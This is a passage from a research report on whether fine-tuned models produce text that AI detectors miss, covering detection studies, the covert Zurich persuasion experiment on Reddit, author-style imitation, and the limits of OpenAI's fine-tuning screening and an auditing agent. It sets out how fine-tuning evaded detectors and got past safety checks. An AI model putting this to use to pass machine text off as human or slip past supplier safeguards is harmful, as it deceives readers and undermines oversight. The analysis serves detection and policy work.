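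Neither supplier's controls prevented anything, but OpenAI had ways to detect and trace posts that Meta lacked. Because it held the fine-tuned weights, it could have generated thousands of posts from a customer's model and trained a classifier on them, which outside defenders can't do. If it had kept records of the output, it could also have looked up a suspicious post and found the account that generated it. An operator who runs Llama privately, as the CopyCop propaganda network does, leaves Meta no such record. OpenAI would still have needed a reason to investigate, and a request for a casual tweet criticising a government gives very little reason to do so.

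### Recognising a shared parent

People fine-tune a fairly small number of popular parent models, and *PhantomHunter* (2025) uses this to detect machine-written text. Shi, Yang and colleagues ran texts by fine-tuned models through the unmodified parents and found that the word probabilities of related models stayed similar. Their detector runs a text through Llama, Gemma and Mistral models and records the probability each assigns to every word. A neural network trained on these patterns then estimates which family the text came from. The detector combines classifiers specialised for each family, giving more weight to the likelier families.

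Shi and colleagues tested PhantomHunter on models fine-tuned on subjects that the detector had not seen in training. One test used computer science abstracts after the detector had been trained on physics and other fields. They measured F1, which is high only if a detector finds most texts of a class and is usually right when it assigns that class. Averaged over human and machine texts, PhantomHunter's F1 was between 96% and 97% on abstracts and on answers to questions. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 99.45% of the machine texts, while four commercial detectors, which did not include GPTZero or Pangram, caught between 33% and 70%. The test set held only about 820 human texts, so a 1% false positive rate is about eight texts, and the result could differ on a larger sample.

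These results are much more encouraging than the Twitter study's, probably in large part because abstracts are far longer than tweets. Even an ordinary classifier trained on sibling models did fairly well, with an average F1 of 80% to 89%. But Shi and colleagues did not test social media posts, and naming the parent model was much harder than spotting machine text, with F1 scores from 48% to 98% depending on the model family and the data.

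The method needs the parent model's weights. Open weights help defenders in this respect, because anyone can build such a detector for Llama, while only OpenAI could build one for GPT-4o.

Other tests check whether one model was derived from another by sending it questions. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compared the outputs of more than 600 models and found 80% to 90% of the derived ones, with 90% to 95% of their identifications correct. *Stemma* (2026) also works through an ordinary text interface. These tests suit a company that suspects a rival's chatbot is derived from its own model, but a platform that sees only finished posts can't use them because it can't question the model that wrote the posts.

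*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test whether text came from a particular model or one derived from it, and the method can work from the text alone. A model memorizes training data it saw late slightly better than data it saw early. Developers shuffle their training data at random, so text from an unrelated model or a person should show no trace of that order. A significant trace is therefore strong evidence that the text came from the developer's model or a derivative. When the researchers could query the suspect model, a result as strong as theirs would arise by chance less than once in a hundred million times for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models.

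Without queries they tried two tests:

- Counting the phrases that a text shares with successive batches of training data took several hundred thousand tokens. The researchers consider this infeasible for short posts, though it might show how much of a platform's text comes from one model.
- Repeating the last part of training on reshuffled data, and checking whether the text looks more probable to the original model than to the copies, took far less text. With 640 tokens, or about twenty tweets, it gave fairly strong evidence for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model.

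In trials on tiny models, the reshuffling test lost its power once the number of fine-tuning documents reached 1% of the number used in the original training. Two thousand tweets are a tiny amount compared with Llama's training data, so the test might still work after fine-tuning for style, but Kuditipudi and colleagues did not try that on a large model. The test also requires the developer's training data and the order in which it was used, so Meta could run it on Llama but a platform or a university could not.

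### Newer models, other languages and longer texts

The Twitter study used models from 2024, did not test Pangram, and covered only short posts in English. Length doesn't fully explain GPTZero's failure, since it did well on the unmodified models' posts, which were not much longer. The study's trained classifier was a version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, but its age probably matters little. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that a fully trained RoBERTa still matches or beats the specialised detectors that accompanied three newer benchmarks. It also found that strong classifiers could confidently label human writing from unfamiliar fields as machine-written.

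In *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) likewise found that both trained classifiers and word-probability methods are fragile when the writing model or style is new. Text from newer models can be hard to detect even without fine-tuning. A detector in *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) was 89% accurate on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it had not seen in training, but only 69% accurate on GPT-5.

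*Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) covers other languages. Models wrote social media posts aimed at particular groups, and existing detectors caught about three quarters of them, from 72% in Ukrainian to 82% in Hungarian. The models worked from prompts, so the study doesn't show how fine-tuning would affect detection in those languages. Robustness research still tends to leave out fine-tuning. For example, *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of attacks on detectors, lists it among the things it did not test.

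### Judging accounts instead of posts

Dawkins and colleagues judged each post alone rather than pooling several, as Chakraborty and colleagues recommend. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, show how much pooling can help. They had chat models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, based on each user's earlier messages, and trained detectors on the results. Their best detector had an AUROC of only 0.72 on single posts by real Twitter bots, but averaging its scores over 20 posts per account raised this to about 0.97. Those bots' own messages had revealed that they were bots, and they predate today's models, so current bots are probably harder to detect.

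Trokhymovych and colleagues did not test fine-tuned models. They argue that fine-tuning takes substantially more resources than prompting and is therefore less likely at scale. This is hard to accept because, at the prices in the Twitter study, even training a separate Llama-3-8B for each of a thousand fake accounts would cost about $300 in total.

Pooling posts by the same author might still work against fine-tuned models if the detector does better than chance. One classifier, trained on a sibling model's output, was 69.4% accurate on GPT-4o's posts. If its errors were independent and equally common in both directions, a majority vote over 21 posts would be right about 97% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because a detector that misclassifies one person's style will get most of that person's posts wrong. Pooling would not help a detector with 50% accuracy, such as GPTZero in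 this study.

Platforms also have evidence that fine-tuning doesn't affect, such as when accounts post and which other accounts they act with. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes a system that combines this evidence with text scores from all of an account's posts. A fine-tuned model would weaken the text scores, but it would not hide the fact that a hundred accounts post in the same minute.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

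Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested machine-written arguments on people without their knowledge. They ran accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where users post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. According to the team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), one of three groups of replies came from a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on earlier comments that had won deltas. The fine-tuning was meant to match the community's style and unwritten rules.

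The fine-tuned model's comments won a delta 9.0% of the time, compared with 2.7% for human comments. Comments from unmodified models won one 16.8% of the time, or 18.0% when the models also received guesses about the user's age, gender and politics. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have made the comments less persuasive, but the other groups also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a large Llama model, so the difference may not be due to fine-tuning alone.

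According to the researchers, no user ever raised the concern that an AI had written the comments. This is field evidence that machine-written text can go unnoticed for months in a community devoted to careful argument. It is only weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning, because nobody challenged the unmodified models' comments either. A researcher also read every comment before it was posted, and some users may have had suspicions they didn't share.

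OpenAI's controls did not prevent the experiment. The training comments were as unremarkable as the tweets in the Canadian study, and the deception happened on Reddit, where OpenAI could not see it. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. By then the accounts had posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

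## Fiction in the style of named authors from fine-tuned GPT-4o

Tweets are short and often carelessly written, so a model can imitate them without writing well. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tried the harder task of fine-tuning GPT-4o to imitate living authors, and compared the results with imitations by trained writers. Their main concern was copyright, and they did not train the models to fool detectors, but after fine-tuning, detectors rarely flagged the text.

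### How the study worked

The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from American master's programmes in creative writing. Five doctoral students in English literature helped them choose 50 award-winning authors, including Virginia Woolf and Sally Rooney, and a passage by each. For every author, three of the writers each wrote an excerpt of up to 450 words in the author's style, covering the same events as the passage. The writers worked from twenty sample excerpts, a description of the style and a detailed summary of the passage. They had no time limit and earned $75 per excerpt.

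GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. For 30 of the living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o model through OpenAI's service. They bought each author's complete works as e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had the ordinary GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage. They then trained the new model to write each passage from its description. The training data excluded the passage that the human writers had imitated. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, which was compared with the three human ones.

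The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 general readers with college degrees. They compared two excerpts at a time without knowing where either came from. In some comparisons, they chose the better-written excerpt. In others, they also saw the author's original and chose the imitation closer to it in voice and style. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance and collected 10,920 judgments, 4,320 of them on the fine-tuned models.

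### Reading the odds ratios

The study reports its results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so an excerpt that wins 75% of its comparisons has odds of 3 to 1. The odds ratio here is the odds that judges choose an AI excerpt, divided by the odds that they choose a human one. Above 1 it favours the AI, and below 1 it favours the human writers. Since one excerpt in each pair has to win, the human odds are the AI odds turned upside down, and the ratio becomes

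odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

where p is the share of comparisons that the AI excerpt wins. An odds ratio of 8.16 corresponds to p = 74%. Judges chose the AI excerpt about three times as often as the human one, and not eight times as often, although Chakrabarty and colleagues write of an 8-fold preference.

The table shows how often judges chose the AI excerpt, with the odds ratio in brackets. The figures for prompting combine the three models.

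| Judges | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Fidelity to style | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| Trained writers | Quality | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| General readers | Fidelity to style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |
| General readers | Quality | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preference on both style and quality. General readers had already liked the prompted models' prose slightly better than the human writers', and fine-tuning widened the gap. Dropping Claude and Gemini doesn't explain the trained writers' reversal, because the prompted GPT-4o alone won only 32% of their comparisons on style and 19% on quality.

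With both groups of judges pooled, the fine-tuned model won most style comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors and most quality comparisons for 28. The exception on style was Tony Tulathimutte, whose model won only 18% of the style comparisons.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper about the same writers, reports more lopsided figures, probably because it counts each pair once, by the majority of its three judges. The writers preferred human work in 82.7% of cases with prompting and AI work in 62% after fine-tuning. The paper also reports that general readers mostly cared whether a text was clear and easy to follow, while the trained writers looked at narrative voice, imagery and syntax.

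### Weak points in the comparison

The models beat people, mostly aged 25 to 35, who were imitating the novelists' styles for $75. According to Literary Hub's podcast page *Vauhini Vara and Karan Mahajan*, creative writing students preferred AI imitations to the novelists' own writing or couldn't tell the difference, but this study did not compare the two.

The researchers generated a new fine-tuned excerpt if the first copied the original or left out part of the required content, and then had the ordinary GPT-4o correct grammar, typos and awkward phrases. At least one human excerpt reached the judges with "fantasizing" misspelt. Proofreading might explain some of the fine-tuned excerpts' advantage on quality, which was small among the trained writers, but it can hardly explain their much larger advantage on style.

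There was only one fine-tuned excerpt per author, so an unusually good or bad excerpt could decide an author's result. The study's margins of error allow for differences between readers but not between texts. The researchers had planned an analysis that allowed for both, but dropped it because the calculations did not converge reliably. The finding on style is safe, since the result was in the same direction for 29 of the 30 authors. The trained writers' 58% on quality is less safe, since the published interval already runs from 52% to 64% and would probably be wider if it allowed for differences between texts.

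It is also unclear how much the models relied on memorised text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and Mireshghallah (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and two other models to expand plot summaries into full text, which is nearly the same task. Given only descriptions of scenes, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data, including single stretches of more than 460 words. They had evidently memorised the books in pretraining, and fine-tuning led them to reproduce the text. When Chakrabarty and colleagues checked their final excerpts for copying, phrases that also occur in the author's books made up at most 10.2% of the words, and for five authors there were none. The wording is therefore mostly new, but a model that has partly memorised the original scene may still have an advantage in imitating it.

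### Why the detectors stopped flagging the text

Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the excerpts through Pangram and GPTZero and counted one as flagged if its score for machine writing reached 0.9 out of 1. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones. Pangram's 3% is one excerpt out of thirty, so its true detection rate for fine-tuned text could be anywhere from almost zero to about 17%, which is still far below 97%. An ordinary chat model had corrected the grammar of the fine-tuned excerpts just before the test, but this light edit did not bring back enough of a chatbot's style to trigger the detectors.

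Clichés are part of the explanation. The researchers had Claude list the clichés in each excerpt, kept those that two of the researchers independently confirmed, and calculated what share of the excerpt's words belonged to clichés. This share correlated with Pangram's score at 0.60. In its prompted imitation of Tulathimutte, for example, GPT-4o compared email subject lines to tarot cards and a few dull weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. All three trained judges preferred a human version, and each objected to at least one of those comparisons. When the judges compared the fine-tuned model's version with the same human excerpt, all three preferred the model's.

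Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that fine-tuning removed clichés from the prose and didn't just hide its origin. Changing words only to pass a detector could leave the prose as trite as before, and readers with good taste would still dislike it. Their evidence is that, with prompting, the trained writers tended to dislike the same texts that the detector Pangram flagged. An excerpt with a Pangram score of 0.1 had a 69% chance of winning on quality, compared with 31% for one with a score of 0.9. Clichés accounted for about 16% of this link. After fine-tuning, a high score no longer lowered an excerpt's chance of winning, and clichés accounted for about 1%.

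That last figure is weak evidence, because Pangram flagged only one fine-tuned excerpt, which left hardly any variation to explain. The judges' choices are better evidence. The same trained writers who rejected the prompted prose as overwrought tended to prefer the fine-tuned prose, which suggests those faults were gone. But clichés explained only about a sixth of the link even for the prompted prose, so fine-tuning must have changed much else.

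This fits the evidence from base models that detectors respond to habits acquired in assistant training. Pangram's *When Will AI Become Undetectable?* (2026) treats each model as an author whom the detector has to recognise. On that account, thirty fine-tuned models are thirty authors new to the detector. The fine-tuned models evaded detection as a side effect of writing better, because trained readers disliked the same habits that made the prompted models detectable.

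### What a flag is worth

Suppose a publisher receives 1,000 manuscripts, of which models wrote 100, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of human work. The share of flags that are right is

100d / (100d + 900f)

where d is the detection rate and f the false positive rate. With f at 1%, the detector flags 9 human manuscripts whatever the machine-written ones are like. If the models were only prompted and d is 97%, it also flags 97 machine-written manuscripts, and a flag is right 97 times out of 106, or about 92% of the time. If they were all fine-tuned and d is 3%, it flags 3 machine-written manuscripts, and a flag is right 3 times out of 12, or 25%. At the top of the plausible range, with d at 17%, the figure would be 65%.

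A clean result also becomes much less informative when the detection rate falls. At 97% detection, only 3 of the 894 unflagged manuscripts come from models, but at 3% detection, 97 of the 988 do, almost the same proportion as before screening.

The 1% false-positive rate is a pessimistic assumption for Pangram. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts, or 0.02%. At that rate, the publisher could expect to accuse no human authors in most years, and about 94% of flags would be right even with 3% detection. The publisher would still miss 97 of the 100 machine-written manuscripts. Epoch AI found that another detector, Originality.ai, wrongly flagged 16 of 165 human-written fiction passages, nearly 10%. With that error rate and 3% detection, the publisher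 would accuse about 87 human authors for every 3 machine-written manuscripts it caught.

Real machine-written submissions would probably come from both prompted and fine-tuned models. If the split were even, the detector would catch about 50 of the 100, and about 85% of its flags would be correct at the 1% false positive rate. An editor who checked the flagged manuscripts would find the detector fairly reliable and would have no reason to suspect that it had missed half the machine-written ones.

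### Newer detectors and whole books

Detectors have changed since 2025. Pangram reported that version 3.1 performed significantly better on creative writing. Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro imitate real authors from five sample passages. Pangram 3.3.2 missed 1 of 99 fiction passages and 25 of 99 scientific ones, while GPTZero missed 2 and 24. Fiction produced by prompting alone is therefore still easy to catch, even from much better models than GPT-4o, but scientific writing often escapes detection. Epoch AI did not test fine-tuned models, so it remains unclear whether the newer detectors would catch their output.

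A novel gives a detector far more text than a 450-word excerpt does. If Pangram flagged 3% of the 500-word passages in a 100,000-word novel by a fine-tuned model, it would flag about 6 of 200. If it wrongly flagged 0.04% of human passages, only about one human novel in thirteen would contain a flagged passage, so the machine-written novel would stand out. This assumes that the 3% applies evenly to all the models, but the single flagged excerpt could equally mean that Pangram would always flag one author's model and never the other 29.

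The study also did not test whether a fine-tuned model can sustain a plot, but whole books containing machine-written text do sell. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran Pangram 3.3 on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction sold on Amazon. In 20% of the books, the detector flagged more than a quarter of the text. These books accounted for 12.1% of sales in the period around their release, and none of the books in the sample disclosed whether it contained AI text. This second study does not show how many authors used fine-tuned models. Like other counts that rely on detectors, the 20% is probably too low, because a novel written by a fine-tuned model would be grouped with books containing "light" AI text if the detector flagged only 3% of its passages.

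### Who could do it, and whether intent matters

Any customer of OpenAI's fine-tuning service could have repeated the experiment without access to the model's weights. Fine-tuning cost between $22 and $273 per author, with a median of $78. Generating 100,000 words added $3, for a median total of $81. Chakrabarty and colleagues compare this with the $25,000 their trained writers would earn for the same number of words, a saving of 99.7%. The comparison leaves out the work of steering the model and editing its drafts into a book, so the real saving would be smaller.

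The fiction took more preparation than the tweets, because somebody had to convert the e-books to text, cut them up and pair each passage with a description. A person with modest programming skills could do that. The author's books were scarcer, but a few were enough, and Tulathimutte had published only two. Across the 30 authors, the amount of training text had no detectable relationship with how often the model won.

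OpenAI's screening of training data evidently did not stop any of the thirty models, and it is hard to think of a rule against evasion that would have. The researchers wanted good imitations, so a ban on fine-tuning *in order to* defeat detectors would not have covered them, and a dishonest customer could submit the same file with the same explanation. A supplier could instead run a detector on a custom model's output before releasing the model to the customer, to test whether its text has become harder to detect. That would have caught these models, but also those of a novelist who wants drafts in their own voice or a company that dislikes chatbot prose. The test can't distinguish customers who will deceive someone from those who won't.

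### Copyright as a possible limit

A supplier can tell what is in a training file more easily than why someone uploaded it. In this study, every example named the author whose style the model should imitate, and the files contained whole published books. If copyright law made suppliers or customers liable for such training, suppliers would have a reason to check files for it.

American copyright law protects the expression in particular works, not an author's style. The dispute is over whether the copying that training requires is fair use. Courts weigh four factors, including the effect on the market for the copied work. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon argue that fine-tuning on a single author's books should not be fair use if the model then produces imitations, because readers may buy those instead. They think general training on many books has a stronger claim, and suggest it might be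 allowed if the developer blocks imitations of individual authors or discloses that the text is machine-written.

The courts have not settled the matter. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but accepted that a flood of competing AI books could count as market harm if authors proved it. He expected well-known authors to suffer least. The blind comparisons suggest otherwise, but their evaluators didn't know each text's origin, while book buyers can see the cover and author. The Amazon study offers some of the missing market evidence. Revenue per selling book fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight among books with no detected AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that these are associations, so other market changes may be partly responsible.

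A model's output can also infringe copyright. Cader (2025) reported in *Academic Study Shows General Readers May Prefer AI Generated Text* that Judge Sidney Stein had allowed authors' claims against OpenAI to proceed because ChatGPT's summaries and sequel outlines might copy protected plots, settings and characters. Long verbatim passages would be a clearer case. Screening training files for copyrighted books wouldn't prevent such passages, because Liu and Mireshghallah got comparable results after fine-tuning on public-domain books.

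Copyright could deter only some users from generating text that evades detection. It could deter a company from selling imitations of Margaret Atwood's writing through a hosted service. It would do much less to deter someone using a private copy of an open-weight model, because an author who can't recognise the output as machine-written is unlikely to discover what the model was trained on. It also gives no grounds to refuse people who train on their own writing, licensed work or work whose copyright has expired.

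## OpenAI's fine-tuning service and its closure

The GPT-4o models that wrote the tweets and the imitations of novelists stayed on OpenAI's computers, so the company could read the training files, test the finished models and watch how customers used them. It did all of this to some extent, but both groups of researchers still got models that wrote text the detectors mostly missed. On 6 January 2027 OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs, for reasons that seem unrelated to text that evades detectors.

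### What OpenAI sold, and to whom

In August 2023, OpenAI added the chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo to its fine-tuning service, which already offered versions of GPT-3. Training cost $8 per million tokens, so in the company's example, three passes over a file of 100,000 tokens cost $2.40. From the start, OpenAI advertised "custom tone" as one of the uses, which would let a business give the model its brand's voice.

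On the same day, OpenAI released two base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, which customers could use as they were or fine-tune. The latter is the model that matched human style so well in the benchmark by Milička and colleagues. Anyone who wanted prose that didn't read like a chatbot's could therefore pay OpenAI to use davinci-002, without needing an open-weight model.

By April 2024 thousands of organisations had fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models, according to AIwire (2024). Most were probably for routine tasks. Indeed, a job site, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain to applicants why a vacancy suited them, which let it shorten its prompts by 80%.

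OpenAI extended fine-tuning to GPT-4o in August 2024, for developers on every paid plan. Training cost $25 per million tokens, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), and for the first five weeks each organisation got a million training tokens a day free. The $26 job in the Twitter study used about a million tokens, so it would have cost almost nothing during those weeks. Output from the fine-tuned model cost $15 per million tokens. A tweet of average human length is about 35 tokens, so generating 100,000 tweets would have cost roughly $50, plus a charge for the prompts.

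The GPT-4.1 models came in 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI was still charging its remaining customers $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1 and $5 for GPT-4.1 mini. It also offered reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini, a reasoning model, for $100 an hour. In this method the customer supplies a grader that scores the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards higher scores.

OpenAI offered reinforcement fine-tuning only to verified organisations, but any paid account could train GPT-4.1 nano on ordinary examples, McKay reported on the website Maginative. In April 2025 Singh reported in *Business Standard* that OpenAI would ask organisations for a government-issued ID before they could use certain advanced models, to reduce unsafe use. Each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. Under the stricter rules now in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may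 also ask for a selfie or business records, and each person can verify only one account or organisation.

An identity check can't reveal anything about a training file. It may deter people who don't want to show a passport to the company whose model they plan to misuse, and it makes an account easier to trace afterwards. Both research teams changed GPT-4o's style by training it on examples, which required only a paid account.

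### What the checks looked for

From the launch in 2023, OpenAI passed training files through its Moderation API, an automatic filter for harmful text, and through another system built on GPT-4. In January 2024 Stanford HAI reported that fine-tuning on ten examples had undone most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, a 2025 UK AI Security Institute paper by Davies, Winsor and colleagues, showed that any defence that checks samples one by one is limited in principle.

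Those findings concern customers who want a harmful model, so there is harm to detect, even if only in the finished model. Fine-tuning on ordinary prose leaves no such harm to detect, so better screening for harm won't catch it.

OpenAI also tests the finished model before the customer can use it. Its developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, lists thirteen categories of harm, including hate, threats, self-harm, sexual content, violence and advice on illicit acts. If too many of the model's answers fail in one category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed. The propaganda category covers praise or assistance for ideologies that violate OpenAI's policies, which leaves out nearly everything that fake voters might post about a tax or a trade deal. None of the thirteen categories concerns whether readers can tell that a machine wrote the text.

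A model trained on ordinary prose might still fail OpenAI's tests by accident. Training on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, and OpenAI probably tests for this, since customers on the OpenAI Developer Community forum mention a test called "refusals_v3". A crime writer's model might describe too many injuries to pass the violence test. The tests may therefore be more likely to stop a novelist than someone inventing supporters for a campaign, though they stopped neither the tweet models nor any of the thirty models of novelists.

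Tests of this kind also block customers for no good reason. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer whose model planned data analyses complained that a training file that had passed earlier now produced a model that failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. A supplier with hundreds of thousands of custom models can't tolerate many such mistakes, and a test for human-sounding prose would cause many more.

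The remaining control is monitoring how the models are used. When GPT-4o fine-tuning opened, OpenAI said that it continuously ran automated safety tests on custom models and monitored usage for breaches of its policies. Monitoring was the best chance of noticing astroturfing, because requests can reveal what the training file does not. An account that asks for a thousand short political posts an hour, each from a different invented person, looks odd however natural the posts sound. But the Canadian researchers sent similar requests, and a company simulating customer feedback might too. Monitoring also gives no pattern to detect when a student requests only one essay a fortnight.

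### An agent that audits custom models

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested a more thorough check, in which a language model investigates each fine-tuning job before the customer can use the result. Schulman works at Thinking Machines, which runs the fine-tuning service Tinker and so has custom models of its own to police.

The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions and a set of tools but no special training. It could read individual lines of the training file, or have another model search the whole file for anything suspicious. It could put the same question to the model before and after fine-tuning and compare the answers. It could also run code and test a model on 330 harmful requests, either in their standard form or adapted to whatever it had noticed in the training file. The agent chose the order of its work, then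 gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10, where 0 to 2 means minimal risk and 9 or 10 means severe and systematic safety failures. The supplier picks a threshold and treats any job that reaches it as malicious.

For the test, the researchers trained eight harmful models and five harmless ones through OpenAI's service. All eight harmful models had got past the existing defences. The agent audited every model twenty times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones per set. The table shows how often the agent flagged the harmful models at three false positive rates.

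| What the agent could use | No false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training file | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training file and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus the adapted harm test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Training file and questions, ten audits and a final review | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

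The main result is a detection rate of 56.2%, or 90 of the 160 audits of harmful jobs, at a false positive rate of 1%. This result depends on very little data, because 1% of the audits of harmless jobs is a single audit, which scored 9. Raising the threshold to 10 removes that false alarm but also loses 80 of the 90 detections, which is why the full set of tools did so badly when the researchers allowed no false positives. A supplier would do better with the method in the last row of the table, where the agent audited a job ten times and another copy read the ten reports, investigated further and gave the final score. This caught about half the harmful jobs without any false alarms.

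The agent's most useful tool was the ability to read the training file. Asking questions was nearly useless on its own, because the agent didn't know what to ask until it had seen what the customer had taught the model.

The agent had grounds for some of its high scores for harmless models. One model, trained on Kashmiri, occasionally answered harmful requests that it should have refused, though not very coherently. But the agent also gave high scores to a model trained on proteins and disease because it mistook the training data for false medical information. Five harmless models can't represent everything that real customers upload, so the false positive rate in practice might be well above 1%. Even at 1%, if 100 of 100,000 jobs were malicious, the agent would catch 56 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. Egler and colleagues accept that the agent isn't ready for use and that attackers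 would often get past it. They also expect attackers to write training files that mislead it, although their own attempts to distract it failed.

OpenAI could afford to audit fine-tuning jobs. An audit using the training file and questions cost about $1, while the researchers' average fine-tuning job cost $120. The tweet models cost much less than that to train, but auditing each one would still have added only about a dollar. Claude Sonnet 4 is also an old model now, and a current one would probably be a better auditor.

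As built, the agent would not help against evasive text. Its instructions cover whether the model refuses harmful requests, whether its answers could do real damage, whether it responds harmfully to innocent questions and whether bad behaviour in one field has spread to others. A model trained on old tweets should get a low score, which would be correct by those criteria.

The design would be easy to adapt, though, because the agent already compares the model before and after training. Given a detector, the agent could have both versions write passages from the same prompts and count how many of each version's passages are flagged. It could also check the training file for signs of the model's intended use, such as instructions to pose as many different members of the public.

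A supplier still couldn't tell honest customers from dishonest ones if their files looked alike. It might do better to allow models that write human-sounding prose than to block them all, and to keep their output for longer than usual so that it could trace a text if someone complained. Honest customers would then have somewhat less privacy, but they could keep using their models.

### Why GPT-4.1 nano kept sounding like a machine

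One experiment raises the possibility that OpenAI's service made it harder to produce text that evades detectors. Xu and colleagues used the service to train GPT-4.1 nano, a small chat model, on the same data they had used to train open-weight Llama and Qwen models to rewrite text. When GPT-4.1 nano rewrote 256 machine-written passages, it kept the meaning well, but the detectors GPTZero and Pangram gave the rewrites a low probability of being human. Repeated rewriting didn't help, although each round had raised the open-weight models' scores.

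Xu and colleagues guess that OpenAI mixes extra assistant training into its customers' fine-tuning jobs, or adds something when it runs the finished models, but they could not check this. If they are right, OpenAI would have had a control that worked on style, possibly without intending it.

The results for GPT-4o count against the idea, at least as a general rule. Those models were fine-tuned through the same service, and detectors still missed most of their tweets and fiction. OpenAI may have changed the service later, or may treat its smallest model differently, but there is no direct evidence of either.

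The difference between GPT-4.1 nano and the GPT-4o models may have more ordinary explanations, such as the task or model size. GPT-4.1 nano had to rewrite a finished machine text and keep its meaning, whereas the GPT-4o models wrote from summaries and could choose their own words. The task can't fully explain the difference, since open-weight chat models managed the rewriting. Size doesn't fully explain it either, because the method raised the scores of a Qwen model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

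OpenAI's training may have changed less of the model. Xu and colleagues got a similar result when they restricted training to the last layer of an open-weight Qwen model: the meaning stayed mostly intact and the human scores were low. People with the weights can control how much of the model the training alters, but customers of a hosted service can't. This explanation doesn't require a hidden safety measure, but it does assume that a shallow change was enough for GPT-4o and not for GPT-4.1 nano. One failed run on one model isn't enough evidence to choose between these explanations, and a university would be unwise to rely on text from hosted models being detectable.

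### Searching stored outputs

If OpenAI keeps the text its hosted models produce, it can search those records to find out whether one of them wrote a disputed text. The search doesn't depend on how human the text sounds, whereas a detector estimates whether it looks machine-written. In the title of a 2023 paper that Xu and colleagues cite, Krishna and colleagues called such retrieval "an effective defense" against paraphrasing.

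An exact copy is easy to find. If the user has edited the text, the search has to accept near matches, and then some human texts will match by coincidence. Let p be the chance that a human text matches any one stored output, and N the number of stored outputs. If the matches are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

which is close to Np when Np is small. With a billion stored outputs and a tolerance of 1%, p must be no more than one in 100 billion. For a 600-word essay that may be realistic, because people don't write the same 600 words by chance. For a tweet saying that the prime minister should resign, it is hopeless. The search works much better if there is already a suspect. An account with 10,000 outputs allows a p of one in a million, and several matching posts from the same account would be strong evidence even if each match alone was weak.

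The records also have to exist when somebody asks for them. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or to protect its services or other people from harm. The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit ran for about four months, so under the 30-day rule OpenAI would have deleted the records of most of the comments before it ended. The logs can also be gone by the time a marker reads an essay, and a novel takes more than a month to reach bookshops.

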